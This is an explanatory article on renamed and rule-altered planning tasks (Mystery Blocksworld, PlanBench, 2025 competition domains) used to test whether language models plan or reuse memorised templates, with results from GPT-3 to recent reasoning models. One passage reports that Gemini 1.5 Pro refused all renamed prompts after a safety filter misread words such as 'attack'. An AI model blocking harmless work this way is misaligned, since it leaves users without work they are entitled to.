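# Altered rules and renamed planning problems as tests of whether language models plan

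## The question and the two kinds of altered task

Experimenters use altered-task tests to find out how language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, arrive at correct answers. They take a task that a model does well, replace its vocabulary or change its rules, and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. For puzzles and games that require a sequence of moves, the question is whether the model got its original answers by planning. Planning here means working out what each action would lead to under the stated rules, and using that to choose a sequence that reaches the goal.

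A correct plan can also come about without any of that work. Training text contains enormous numbers of recipes, itineraries and solved puzzles, and a model may reuse a remembered solution or solution pattern (a template) because the task looks familiar. The resulting plan can be identical to one that the model worked out. In *PlanBench*, a collection of planning tests for language models, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) complained that most claims about planning ability came from common-sense tasks, where planning and retrieval are hard to tell apart. A companion paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), separated two jobs that are often both called planning: discovering which actions exist and what they do, and choosing suitable actions and ordering them so that no step interferes with another. Training on a wide range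 of text helps a great deal with discovery. Wedding plans and recipes require little ordering, and readers tolerate gaps in them, so a good wedding plan is weak evidence that a model can plan.

The difference matters for judging AI risk because some of the main arguments about risk concern systems that plan. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the worry that capable AI systems might seek power over humans because power helps with almost any objective. He limited the argument to systems that do "agentic planning", meaning that they use a model of the world to form plans that serve their objectives, and then carry those plans out. A system can qualify whatever algorithm it runs, provided it comes close enough to choosing actions by their modelled outcomes that people can predict its behaviour on that assumption. He wrote that one can imagine GPT-3, a large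 language model of the time, doing something like agentic planning as it generates text, but that the outputs observed so far "need not tell us directly" whether it does. Writing an excellent business plan on request would count as agentic planning only if the system generated the plan in order to choose outputs that promote its objectives.

Puzzle tests therefore cover only part of Carlsmith's definition. The prompt supplies the objective, so the tests do not show whether the model would pursue one of its own. They can test whether it uses a world model, that is, whether it still chooses actions by their consequences when those consequences, or the words for them, are unusual. On familiar tasks, a model that plans would behave the same way as one that relies on a large stock of templates.

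### Planning problems and Blocksworld

Both papers from Valmeekam's group use the simplest formal setting, the classical planning problem. A state is a list of the facts that hold at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A problem consists of a domain (the kinds of fact and action available), an initial state *I*, and a goal *G*, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from *I*, meets each action's preconditions, and ends in a state containing every fact in *G*.

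Write *T*(*s*, *a*) for the state that follows from action *a* in state *s*. If *s* lacks any precondition of *a*, then *T*(*s*, *a*) is undefined and the plan fails there. Otherwise

*T*(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which means: strike out the facts that the action deletes, then put in the facts that it adds. Working out consequences in a classical planning problem comes down to computing *T* correctly, many times, for sequences one may end up discarding.

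Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) described its syntax in the language's manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition held that year. They hoped that a common notation would lead to standard problem sets and measured comparisons between planners. A classical planner is a search program that can find a plan from a PDDL description, and the meanings of the names don't help it. A second program, the validator, executes a proposed plan step by step and checks that each step is allowed and that the goal is met at the end.

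Blocksworld is the standard example. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a single hand moves them one at a time, using four actions. Five kinds of fact describe any state: `on x y` (x sits directly on y), `ontable x`, `holding x`, `handempty`, and `clear x` (nothing sits on x and the hand is not holding it).

| Action | Must hold before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
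| `pick-up x` | `clear x`, `ontable x`, `handempty` | `holding x` | `clear x`, `ontable x`, `handempty` |
| `put-down x` | `holding x` | `clear x`, `ontable x`, `handempty` | `holding x` |
| `stack x y` | `holding x`, `clear y` | `on x y`, `clear x`, `handempty` | `holding x`, `clear y` |
| `unstack x y` | `on x y`, `clear x`, `handempty` | `holding x`, `clear y` | `on x y`, `clear x`, `handempty` |

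A two-block problem starts with A on B, B on the table and the hand empty. The goal is `on B A`. The hand can't pick up B first because B is not clear. The legal first move is `unstack A B`, which clears B but leaves the hand holding A. The hand must be empty to pick up B, so `put-down A` comes next and leaves both blocks clear on the table. `pick-up B` and `stack B A` then reach the goal. The plan has four steps, and each step after the first depends on facts that earlier steps made true.

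A model could produce those four steps by tracking the facts or by reproducing a memorized way to swap two blocks. Blocksworld even has a template that solves every solvable instance with no need to look ahead: unstack all the blocks onto the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up.

Some sample outputs in Valmeekam and colleagues' paper show how hard it is to diagnose a single plan. The researchers gave GPT-4 the PDDL rules and one solved example, in which the two blocks of a tower had to swap places. The new problem had A on B and D on C, and the goal was to get C onto A. The correct first move is to lift D off C. GPT-4 instead lifted A off B, put it down, and tried to pick up C while D was still on it. Its four steps follow the same pattern as the plan in the solved example, which suggests copying. But when given the same problem in English, with colours instead of letters,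 GPT-4 returned a valid six-step plan that put every block on the table and then built the stack. Two of the steps were unnecessary. GPT-4 may have searched inefficiently for a plan, or it may have followed the all-purpose template, and a validator would accept the plan in either case.

### Renaming

Removing the familiar words is one way to separate the two explanations. A renaming is a one-to-one map φ that gives every action, property or object a new name and changes nothing else. In one renaming that Valmeekam and colleagues used, `pick-up` becomes `attack`, `put-down` becomes `succumb`, `stack` becomes `overcome`, `unstack` becomes `feast`, `on` becomes `craves` and `clear` becomes `province`. The plan for swapping two blocks is then `feast A B`, `succumb A`, `attack B`, `overcome B A`.

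What makes this a renaming and not a new puzzle is the condition

*T*(φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = φ(*T*(*s*, *a*)),

where *T* on the left follows the renamed rules and *T* on the right the original ones. In words: translating a state and an action and then computing the result gives the same answer as computing the result and then translating it. If one side is undefined, so is the other. The initial state and goal become φ(*I*) and φ(*G*).

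It follows that a plan is valid exactly when its renamed version is. Both start in matching states, *I* and φ(*I*). Whenever they are in matching states, the condition guarantees that the next step is either legal in both versions and leads to matching states again, or illegal in both. At the end, φ(*s*) contains all of φ(*G*) exactly when *s* contains all of *G*, because φ never merges two names into one. Renaming also keeps the shortest plans shortest and leaves the number of wrong moves unchanged. *PlanBench* notes that the original and disguised domains are identical to a standard planner.

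So if a model's accuracy falls on a renamed task, the new names must be the cause, since the structure of the problem is unchanged. The names may prevent the model from using its templates, or they may make the rules harder to read and keep apart, which would hamper a genuine planner too.

Steady accuracy is no easier to interpret, because a model may be able to undo the renaming. Planning theorists call a map like φ, from one problem to another, an isomorphism. *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024), a study of problems in essentially the format described above (STRIPS is its traditional name), mentions a mechanical way to find one, which is to draw each problem as a coloured graph and give both graphs to a solver that looks for a match. This method uses only the structure of the problems, so it works whatever the words mean. A language model that detects, by this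 or any other method, that `feast` behaves like `unstack` can translate the problem back into Blocksworld, apply what it has memorised, and translate the answer into the new vocabulary.

A model can also reproduce a template under new names without decoding them. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the four-block problem in the renamed PDDL, with a solved example in the same vocabulary. GPT-4 repeated its earlier mistake, translated exactly into the new names: `feast A B`, `succumb A`, `attack C`, `overcome C A`. One printed case can't support a general claim, and the prompt supplied the pattern to copy. But the case does show that a model can give the same answer under new names without attending to the consequences of the actions.

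### Changing the rules

The other kind of alteration keeps the words but changes the rules. Suppose the table has room for only two blocks. A sits on B, C stands beside them, and the goal is again to have B on A. The old plan now fails at its second step, because B and C leave no room to put A down. A plan that follows the new rule puts A on C instead: `unstack A B`, `stack A C`, `pick-up B`, `stack B A`. It has no more steps than the old plan and needs no new kind of reasoning, but the planner must keep track of the space on the table.

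In general, a rule-changed task alters *T*, the starting set-up, or the goal, so that correct answers can differ. Altering the starting set-up counts as a rule change only where convention fixes that set-up. Every Blocksworld instance has its own initial state, so a new initial state just makes another instance, but chess always opens from the same position, and swapping the knights and bishops makes it a different game.

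An altered rule can change the correct answer, but does not always do so. If the only blocks are A and B, a table that holds just two blocks imposes no constraint, and the old plan still works. A test with many such items would give models credit for reusing a template, so whoever builds one has to check that the altered rule makes the old plan fail on the items used.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave this kind of test a general notation in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They treat a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub>: *X* → *Y*, which maps an input *x* to an output *y* under a "world" *w*, the conditions that apply. When the task is addition, the input is a pair of numerals and the number base is part of *w*. The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in ordinary text, in this case base ten, and any other world is counterfactual. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base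 ten and 100 in base nine. The procedure is the same in both (add each column, carry when it reaches the base), but the mapping from questions to answers is different. Here too, some items can't show which base was used, since 14 + 23 is 37 in both.

The model's version of the function, *h*(*f*, *w*, *x*), is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability when one part of the prompt gives the task and the instance and another describes the world. Wu and colleagues compare the scores of *h* in the default and counterfactual worlds on eleven tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. A model with a general procedure for *f* should do about equally well in both worlds, so a gap suggests that its skill is partly tied to the default. They note that this inference requires *f*<sub>w</sub> to be similarly hard in both worlds. They did not try to find worlds that are new to the model,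 and they do not guarantee that base-nine arithmetic, for example, is absent from the training data.

In planning problems, *w* contains the rules, and *x* consists of the initial state and goal. The same *x* may have several correct plans, of which GPT-4's six-step answer was one, so scoring needs a validator, whereas addition needs only an answer key. A rule change yields a different function, while a renaming changes only the words, so the correct plans for φ(*x*) under the renamed rules are the translations of the correct plans for *x*.

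Recognition, the model's identifying the familiar task behind the altered one, therefore affects the two tests differently. A model that recognises Blocksworld under its new names can use the all-purpose template and get full marks without looking ahead. When the table has room for only two blocks, the task is still plainly Blocksworld, but the template fails at the first `put-down`. Familiarity may even do harm there by making the wrong plan the obvious one. Unlike renaming, however, changing the rules may also change how hard the task is. For example, a goal that calls for three blocks side by side on the two-block table has no solution.

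### Where disguised domains came from

Disguised planning problems are older than language models. Drew McDermott gathered the problems for the first international planning competition, held in Pittsburgh in June 1998. According to *AIPS Competitions*, a 2002 account of the early contests, he asked the competitors for problems and wrote some himself, including a "mystery" domain with "semantically useless names" for its objects and operators. Two of the six domains were logistics problems (moving packages about) disguised this way, and the contest also included an undisguised logistics domain.

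The entrants were classical planners. McDermott (2000) reported in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* that there were five, all solving problems in the STRIPS framework with slight extensions. ICAPS's results page, *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, lists the disguised domains as Mystery and Mprime. Both appeared in the opening round, when teams could still tune their programs, and Mprime returned in a second round that allowed no tuning.

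Valmeekam and colleagues say the disguise was meant to check that the planners were truly domain-independent, meaning that they worked from a problem's description and not from built-in knowledge of its subject. Changing an action's name from `drive` to something meaningless has no effect on a program that only searches. But a programmer who expected logistics problems might have added a special routine for trucks, and meaningless names would keep that routine from running. In a language model, the special knowledge comes from training text, and nobody can find it by reading the source code. When Valmeekam's group disguised Blocksworld in the same way, GPT-4 solved almost none of the problems, though it had solved about a third of the originals.

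## Renaming Blocksworld: how it is done and the results from GPT-3 to o1

GPT-4's scores come from *PlanBench*, software by Valmeekam and colleagues that builds and marks tests with little human help. Each domain has its own parts: a PDDL file of the rules, a generator that makes random problems, and a translator between PDDL and English. All domains use the same classical planner, Fast Downward, which supplies solved examples, and the same validator, VAL.

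### From a random problem to a marked plan

The generator made 600 Blocksworld instances of three to five blocks. The instances vary in the length of the shortest plan. Valmeekam and colleagues explain in the companion paper that they also vary in how the parts of the goal interact. Reaching one part may help with another, hinder it, or not affect it.

*PlanBench* offers two kinds of replacement name. "Deceptive" names are ordinary English words with no connection to blocks, such as `feast` and `attack`. "Random" names are strings of sixteen letters and digits. A program substitutes the new names throughout the rules, the initial state and the goal. Researchers came to call the deceptive version "Mystery Blocksworld" and the random version "Randomized Mystery Blocksworld".

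The plan for swapping two blocks illustrates the substitution. It uses the deceptive names given earlier, plus `planet` (the block is on the table), `harmony` (the hand is empty) and `pain` (the hand is holding the block). The initial facts are `craves a b`, `planet b`, `province a` and `harmony`, and the goal is `craves b a`.

| Step, deceptive names | Same step, random names | Facts that hold afterwards (deceptive names) |
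|---|---|---|
| `feast a b` | `xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr a b` | `pain a`, `province b`, `planet b` |
| `succumb a` | `9big8ruzarkkquyu a` | `province a`, `province b`, `planet a`, `planet b`, `harmony` |
| `attack b` | `1jpkithdyjmlikck b` | `pain b`, `province a`, `planet a` |
| `overcome b a` | `2ijg9q8swj2shjel b a` | `craves b a`, `province b`, `planet a`, `harmony` |

As with the original names, the order matters: `attack b` becomes legal only at the third step, once `province b` and `harmony` both hold.

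The meanings of deceptive words may bias a model towards sentences that sound right for attacking and feasting. Random strings have no such meanings, but a model reads each one as several short fragments and has to keep nine of these strings apart. The substitution can also introduce small errors. In the sample random prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues print, the string for `on` has capital letters in the rules but none in the problem. PDDL ignores case, so the mismatch doesn't affect a planner, but a language model has to infer that the two strings name the same relation, which the goal uses.

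The experimenter also chooses between English and PDDL prompts and decides whether to include a solved example. The translator writes the English prompts using a sentence template for each fact and action. The original and renamed English prompts differ in more than their names. The original prompt explains the rules conversationally: you can pick up a block only if your hand is empty, and a block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The renamed prompt lists, for each action, the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts that become true or false afterward. The list is arguably more explicit, but a fall in accuracy between the two English prompts could be partly due to the change of layout. PDDL prompts use the same notation in both versions, so they give a cleaner comparison.

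Marking is automatic. The software turns an English answer back into PDDL for VAL to check. If the software can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

### GPT-3 to GPT-4

The first results were poor even without renaming. In a February 2023 draft, Valmeekam and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM, and found that about 3% of the models' plans worked. The draft excluded answers from which the software could not extract a plan, so its percentages are slightly higher than they would be under the later papers' scoring.

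Valmeekam and colleagues reported the fullest set of results after GPT-4 became available. The table gives the number of correct plans out of 600. InstructGPT-3 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Prompt | Original | Deceptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | English, one example | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | English, one example | 41 | 14 | 5 |
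| GPT-3.5 | English, one example | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | English, one example with every state written out | 214 | 54 | – |
| GPT-4 | PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | – |
| GPT-4 | PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | – |

Most of these models scored so low on the original problems that their scores could not fall much further. We can learn almost nothing about how GPT-3 got its 6 correct plans from its fall to 0. GPT-4 is the first model with an original score high enough for the drop to be informative, and with no example it fell from 35% to almost zero.

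There are two published versions of that result. *PlanBench* used only prompts with one solved example, and GPT-4 produced 206, 26 and 12 correct plans. The companion paper's discussion starts with the prompts without an example, which produced 210, 1 and 0. GPT-4 therefore scored 4% on the deceptive names in one comparison and 0.2% in the other, although the model and the problems were the same. The counts are safer to cite than the percentages, since the companion paper prints 210 of 600 as 34.6% instead of 35%, and *PlanBench* prints 14 of 600 as 0.23% instead of 2.3%.

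The PDDL rows address the concern about layout. GPT-4 was worse at PDDL in general, but without an example it still fell from 106 correct plans to 3 when only the names changed. Renaming alone is therefore enough to eliminate nearly all of its successes, although these rows don't show why.

Two further experiments show that GPT-4's plans for the renamed problems were not close to correct. In the first, the group gave the plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a flawed plan step by step. With the usual names, starting from GPT-4's plan instead of an empty one cut the average number of search steps from 15.8 to 8.9. With the deceptive names, it slightly increased the average, to 16.1. In the second, the group gave GPT-4 VAL's report of the errors in its plan and had it try again, up to fifteen times. Of 50 problems it had failed at first, GPT-4 eventually solved 41 with the usual names and 5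 with the deceptive ones.

The group concluded that whatever success these models had was "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning", because changing the names should not affect reasoning. Other findings in the paper support this conclusion without relying on the renaming. GPT-4 was not consistently better at problems with short plans, though these are easier for a program that searches. InstructGPT-3 also became less accurate on problems it had previously solved when the group put a different solved example in the prompt.

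The prompt with every state written out complicates this picture. Its solved example lists the facts before each step, why the step is legal, and the facts afterwards, and GPT-4 had to do the same in its answer. The group saw no significant improvement from this. The improvement was negligible on the original task, but with the deceptive names the number of correct plans rose from 26 to 54, which is hard to attribute to chance.

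In one failed answer, GPT-4 copied out the initial facts correctly, then chose `attack d` and listed `planet d` among the facts that made this legal, although `planet d` was not in the list it had just written. (In the original terms, block D was on C, not on the table.) GPT-4 produced a valid plan for the same problem in ordinary English, where it also had to write out the states. An error of this kind will ruin a plan whether the model is working out consequences or reproducing a pattern, so at least some of the drop may come from difficulty keeping track of the renamed facts.

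### Larger models and a supplied translation

Over the next year and a half, scores on the original task rose, while scores on the renamed task barely changed. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for ten models on the same 600 problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on the original problems, with 376 correct plans (62.6%) and no example in the prompt, but it produced 5 correct plans when the problems used deceptive names. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus produced 356 correct plans on the original problems and none on the renamed ones. No model reached 5% on the renamed task, with or without an example in the prompt. GPT-4 still had the highest score on that task, with 26 correct plans when given one example.

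These results are harder to dismiss than the GPT-3 ones, because when a model solves 60% of the original problems, its score has plenty of room to fall on the renamed ones. Claude 3 Opus scored far above GPT-4 on the original problems but below it on the renamed ones, so skill on the original task is a poor guide to skill on the renamed one.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on the renamed problems because it returned no output. The logged reason was safety, with a medium probability of dangerous content. The likely cause is the prompt's repeated use of words such as `attack` and `pain`, which suggests that deceptive names can affect results in ways other than hiding the familiar words.

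Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered scores on the original problems and slightly raised them on the versions with deceptive names. Llama 3.1 405B solved 284 of the originals, down from 376, and Claude 3 Opus solved 289, down from 356. With deceptive names, they improved to 21 and 8, respectively. The paper does not explain this difference. Perhaps an example of a familiar task mainly supplies a plan to copy, while an example of an unfamiliar one also shows how the actions work.

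The group then kept the deceptive rules but added a full glossary to the prompt. It explained, for example, that `province a` means nothing is on top of block A, `harmony` means an empty hand, and `feast` means picking up a block from on top of another. The prompt also suggested that the model think in terms of alphabet blocks in towers on a table, and reminded it to answer in the original vocabulary. The group reasoned that because language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the problems in plain Blocksworld terms, the glossary should help it recover most of the accuracy it had lost. With the glossary, GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems.

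Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 can't combine one reasoning operation with another. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had no way of knowing what the words stood for. It also fits poorly with the template explanation. The glossary put blocks, towers and a table back into the prompt, so if GPT-4's original score came from templates that such words trigger, one would expect the score to recover more than it did. But GPT-4 had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back within one answer, and a mistake at any step would produce an invalid plan. The group reports only the overall score, which doesn't show how many of the failures were translation errors.

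### o1 and a fresh set of names

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, in September 2024. Both are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Valmeekam's group tested them within a week. The following month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added a second domain, Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. All the scores below come from prompts without a solved example.

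| Task | Names | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 600 problems | original | 97.8% | 56.6% |
| | deceptive | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| | fresh random | 37.3% | 3.5% |
| Logistics, 200 problems | original | 94% | – |
| | fresh random | 52% | – |

o1-preview's score fell by about 60 percentage points on the random names, which is more than GPT-4's whole score on the original task. The group nevertheless treated the result as a break with the past, with good reason. GPT-4's score fell nearly to zero when the problems were renamed, whereas o1-preview solved more problems with random names than GPT-4 had solved with the ordinary ones. The papers describe earlier language models as "approximate retrievers" and o1 as apparently trained to be an "approximate reasoner". The standard planner Fast Downward remained far ahead of both. It solved every problem in a fraction of a second, while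 o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds for an original problem and 111 for one with random names.

The deceptive naming had by then been public for more than a year and might have been in o1's training data, so the group generated new random strings as names. o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% with the old names to 37.3% with the strings. Having seen the old names in training may explain the 15-point difference, but so could the change from words to strings or a change in the prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues say that the new problems came in a new format with full PDDL descriptions, but their sample prompt for a solvable problem is in English sentences, and the PDDL sample belongs to the unsolvable problems. A new set of ordinary words in the old format would have separated the effect of exposure from the other two. Even so, o1-preview solved more than a third of the problems under names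 that it can't have memorised.

Results on renamed Logistics problems weakly suggest that this was not peculiar to Blocksworld. o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52%, a smaller drop than on Blocksworld with fresh random names. If the only difficulty were keeping meaningless strings apart, the drop should have been larger on Logistics, which has six actions to Blocksworld's four. But one comparison between two different sets of problems can't settle this.

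OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning trace, so it is difficult to say how the model arrived at its correct plans. Its visible answers offer mixed evidence. For a two-block swap under the deceptive names, o1-preview listed the preconditions and effects of each step and got all of them right. For a swap under the random names, it again gave a valid plan, but it said the first step, which lifts one block off another, "reverses the relationship" between them. That step only ends the old relationship, and the reversal comes three steps later. Either the hidden trace was better than the explanation, or o1-preview found the right sequence without a correct account of what each action does.

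The group also counted the reasoning tokens, the pieces of hidden text for which OpenAI charges. On original Blocksworld problems, the number of tokens did not correlate with the number of states a search program has to examine. This is evidence against o1-preview running something like a conventional search, although the group suspected that OpenAI had capped the number of tokens, which would hide any correlation.

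### Longer plans and impossible goals

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1's gains were neither general nor robust, based mainly on two tests that changed the problems themselves. The first test added 110 longer problems, which kept the ordinary names. The original 600 problems need 2 to 16 steps, while the added ones have 6 to 20 blocks and their shortest plans take 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved 23.6% of the added problems, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

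These problems used the familiar names, so renaming did not cause this failure. The all-purpose template (put every block on the table, then build the towers) would have solved all 110 problems, so o1-preview was neither applying it reliably nor searching reliably. One published attempt fails at its fourth step. Six blocks stand in a single tower, and part of the goal is to have B on C. After removing the top block, o1-preview lifted B and placed it on C, which still had two other blocks above it. It appears to have tried to reach a position named in the goal without checking that C was clear. Length was not the only difference from the original 600 problems, because those prompts were in English, while these were in PDDL and required a plan with no commentary. When o1-preview could revise its plans using VAL's error reports, its score rose to 98.2% within seven rounds.

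The result also affects how to interpret the renamed scores. A model with a small chance of error at each step will fail more often as the number of steps grows, and new names may raise that chance.

For the second test, the group took 100 of the small problems and added an `on` fact to each goal that made the goal impossible. One goal, for example, requires both D on C and C on D. The correct response is to say that no plan exists. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, earlier language models had generally never given that response. The group's 2023 paper mentions an exception, GPT-3.5, which declared most of the renamed problems impossible and was wrong each time.

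With the ordinary names, o1-preview recognised 27% of the impossible problems as impossible. For another 19% it returned an empty plan with no explanation, which the group counted as wrong, and for the remaining 54% it wrote a full plan that could not work. With random names it recognised 16%, returned an empty plan for 5%, and wrote a full plan for 79%.

Under the ordinary names, o1-preview never called a solvable problem impossible, so it was right whenever it said that no plan existed. Under the random names, it said this about 11.5% of the solvable problems and 16% of the unsolvable ones, which made the claim almost useless for telling whether a plan existed. Ordinary words make many impossible goals easy to reject, since anyone who knows what blocks are knows that two blocks can't each be on top of the other. With random strings, finding the contradiction requires working through the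 preconditions and effects.

Yet familiar words did not always help. In one answer, o1-preview defended an impossible plan by arguing that A was on B and B was on C, so A was also "on top of" C. The phrase can mean that in English, but under the rules `on` means directly on. The group wrote the unsolvable problems in full PDDL to rule out such readings.

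## Renaming harder, newly generated planning tasks: results for 2025 and 2026 models

Some recent models solve nearly all of *PlanBench*'s small problems, with or without the usual names. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash *PlanBench* problems written in English and asked it directly for a plan. It solved 96.8% of the Logistics problems with the usual names and 97.5% with deceptive ones. It also solved 97.0% of the Blocksworld problems with deceptive names.

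Scores this high are hard to interpret. The Blocksworld problems have only three to five blocks, so a model could be fairly bad at tracking unfamiliar names and still solve most of them. The problems and the deceptive names have also been public for years, so the model may have been trained on both. A more informative test needs problems that the best models often fail and whose solutions are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

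### Eight competition domains and 360 new problems

For *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) took eight domains from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems for each, with the same spread of sizes as the competition's own. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks. The researchers can't guarantee that none of the 360 problems is online, but they think the models are unlikely to have seen them. The domains are well known, though, so a model could still apply a template it learned for a domain to the new problems.

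The renamed version replaces the name of every action, property and object with a random string. This goes further than *PlanBench*, where the blocks kept their letters. A large Blocksworld problem contains hundreds of meaningless strings for the blocks alone. The original and renamed versions are both in PDDL, so a difference in layout can't explain a drop in performance on the renamed version.

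Each prompt contains the rules, the problem, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples. The examples come from other domains (Logistics and Gripper), so a model can't succeed just by copying the pattern of an example, as GPT-4 seems to have done in Blocksworld. The prompt template also states the domain's name, which an experimenter has to hide in the renamed version because it would reveal the original domain. The models had one attempt per problem. They also had no tools, which matters because a model that can run code could write a search program to find the plan. VAL checked every answer.

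The first version of the study compared three language models with one classical planner, LAMA, which looks for any valid plan, not necessarily the shortest. The latest version adds newer models and uses three classical planners, each with 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

| System | Original | Renamed | Drop (points) | Share of original total lost |
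|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 2.5 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4.1, the only language model in the table that is not a reasoning model, solved no problems with new names, repeating the pattern of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Its drop in percentage points looks modest only because it had solved so few problems with the ordinary words. The reasoning models kept most of their successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems with random strings for names than GPT-5 solved with the ordinary words. For comparison, o1-preview had lost about 60 percentage points under random names on problems with at most five blocks.

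A model's score on the original task is still a poor predictor of its score on the renamed one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved 155 and 157 of the original problems, but Gemini solved 53 more of the renamed ones than DeepSeek-R1. Gemini also trailed GPT-5 by 50 problems on the original task but by only six on the renamed one.

The planner solved the same number of problems before and after the renaming, which suggests that the renaming left the problems intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 and the planner's 234 are a fair comparison of how many of these problems each can solve under these limits, but the systems differ in other ways. In the first version, LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and it returns only valid plans. DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of graphics memory or more, and its plans have to be checked with VAL. Corrêa and colleagues do not claim that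 language models can replace planners.

### The drop in each domain

Scores differ greatly between domains, which the totals don't show. The next table gives the first version's results, out of 45 problems per domain. An arrow separates the score on the original problems from the score on the renamed ones, and LAMA's score is the same for both.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Largest problem | LAMA | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
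|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange towers of blocks | 477 blocks | 28 | 19 → 3 | 21 → 28 | 21 → 12 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 18 | 33 → 28 | 38 → 25 | 38 → 33 |
| Floortile | have robots paint floor tiles in a pattern | 899 tiles | 10 | 5 → 0 | 6 → 5 | 10 → 3 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 45 | 27 → 14 | 23 → 9 | 35 → 28 |
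| Rovers | send planetary rovers to collect samples and images | 29 rovers | 34 | 9 → 5 | 6 → 8 | 14 → 10 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked places | 78 boxes | 21 | 10 → 0 | 9 → 5 | 15 → 7 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 15 | 38 → 34 | 30 → 39 | 45 → 38 |
| Transport | deliver packages with several vehicles | 49 vehicles | 33 | 16 → 9 | 22 → 27 | 27 → 21 |

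Gemini 2.5 Pro's small overall drop combines larger losses and gains in different domains. It solved 32 fewer problems across four domains and 23 more across the other four, including seven more in Blocksworld and nine more in Spanner. Some of this must be chance, since each model had one attempt per problem. But the model also wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed problems, which may have helped where familiar names had led to quick answers. Testing a single domain would have been misleading, because random names appeared to help in Blocksworld but the model lost more than half its successes in Miconic.

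After renaming, GPT-5 solved four to nine fewer problems in each domain. As a share of what it had solved before, the loss was smallest in Childsnack and Spanner and largest in Floortile and Sokoban. Spanner has an easy general procedure, which is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and then tighten the nuts. Sokoban has no procedure this simple, and solving it requires looking ahead, because boxes can be pushed but not pulled and one careless push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. The contrast was larger for DeepSeek-R1, which kept 34 of 38 solved problems in Spanner and none of 10 in Sokoban.

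We would expect roughly this pattern if the models could apply a simple procedure under new names more easily than they could a search. We would also expect it if renaming added a fixed amount of difficulty that mattered most on problems already near the model's limit. Blocksworld doesn't fit the first explanation well, because it also has a general procedure, yet DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 to 3 on it after renaming.

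### Long plans and what they cost

The language models in the first version produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a model would need to get each step right about 99.86% of the time (0.5^(1/500)) to have an even chance of finishing a 500-step plan. On the same assumption, o1-preview's 23.6% on problems of 20 to 40 steps corresponds to about 95% per step. Real errors are not independent, and a model can correct some of them before it answers, so these figures only indicate the scale of the improvement.

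Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly as many problems with random names as with the original ones, but it used substantially more reasoning tokens on the problems it solved. Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of this effect. The model may have used the extra tokens to keep track of unfamiliar facts or to translate the problem back into familiar terms.

GPT-5's answers cost about $100 in total and DeepSeek-R1's about $9. If those totals cover both versions of all 360 problems, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per answer and DeepSeek-R1 just over one cent. GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten. DeepSeek-R1 took more than 30 minutes on a few renamed problems and got them all wrong.

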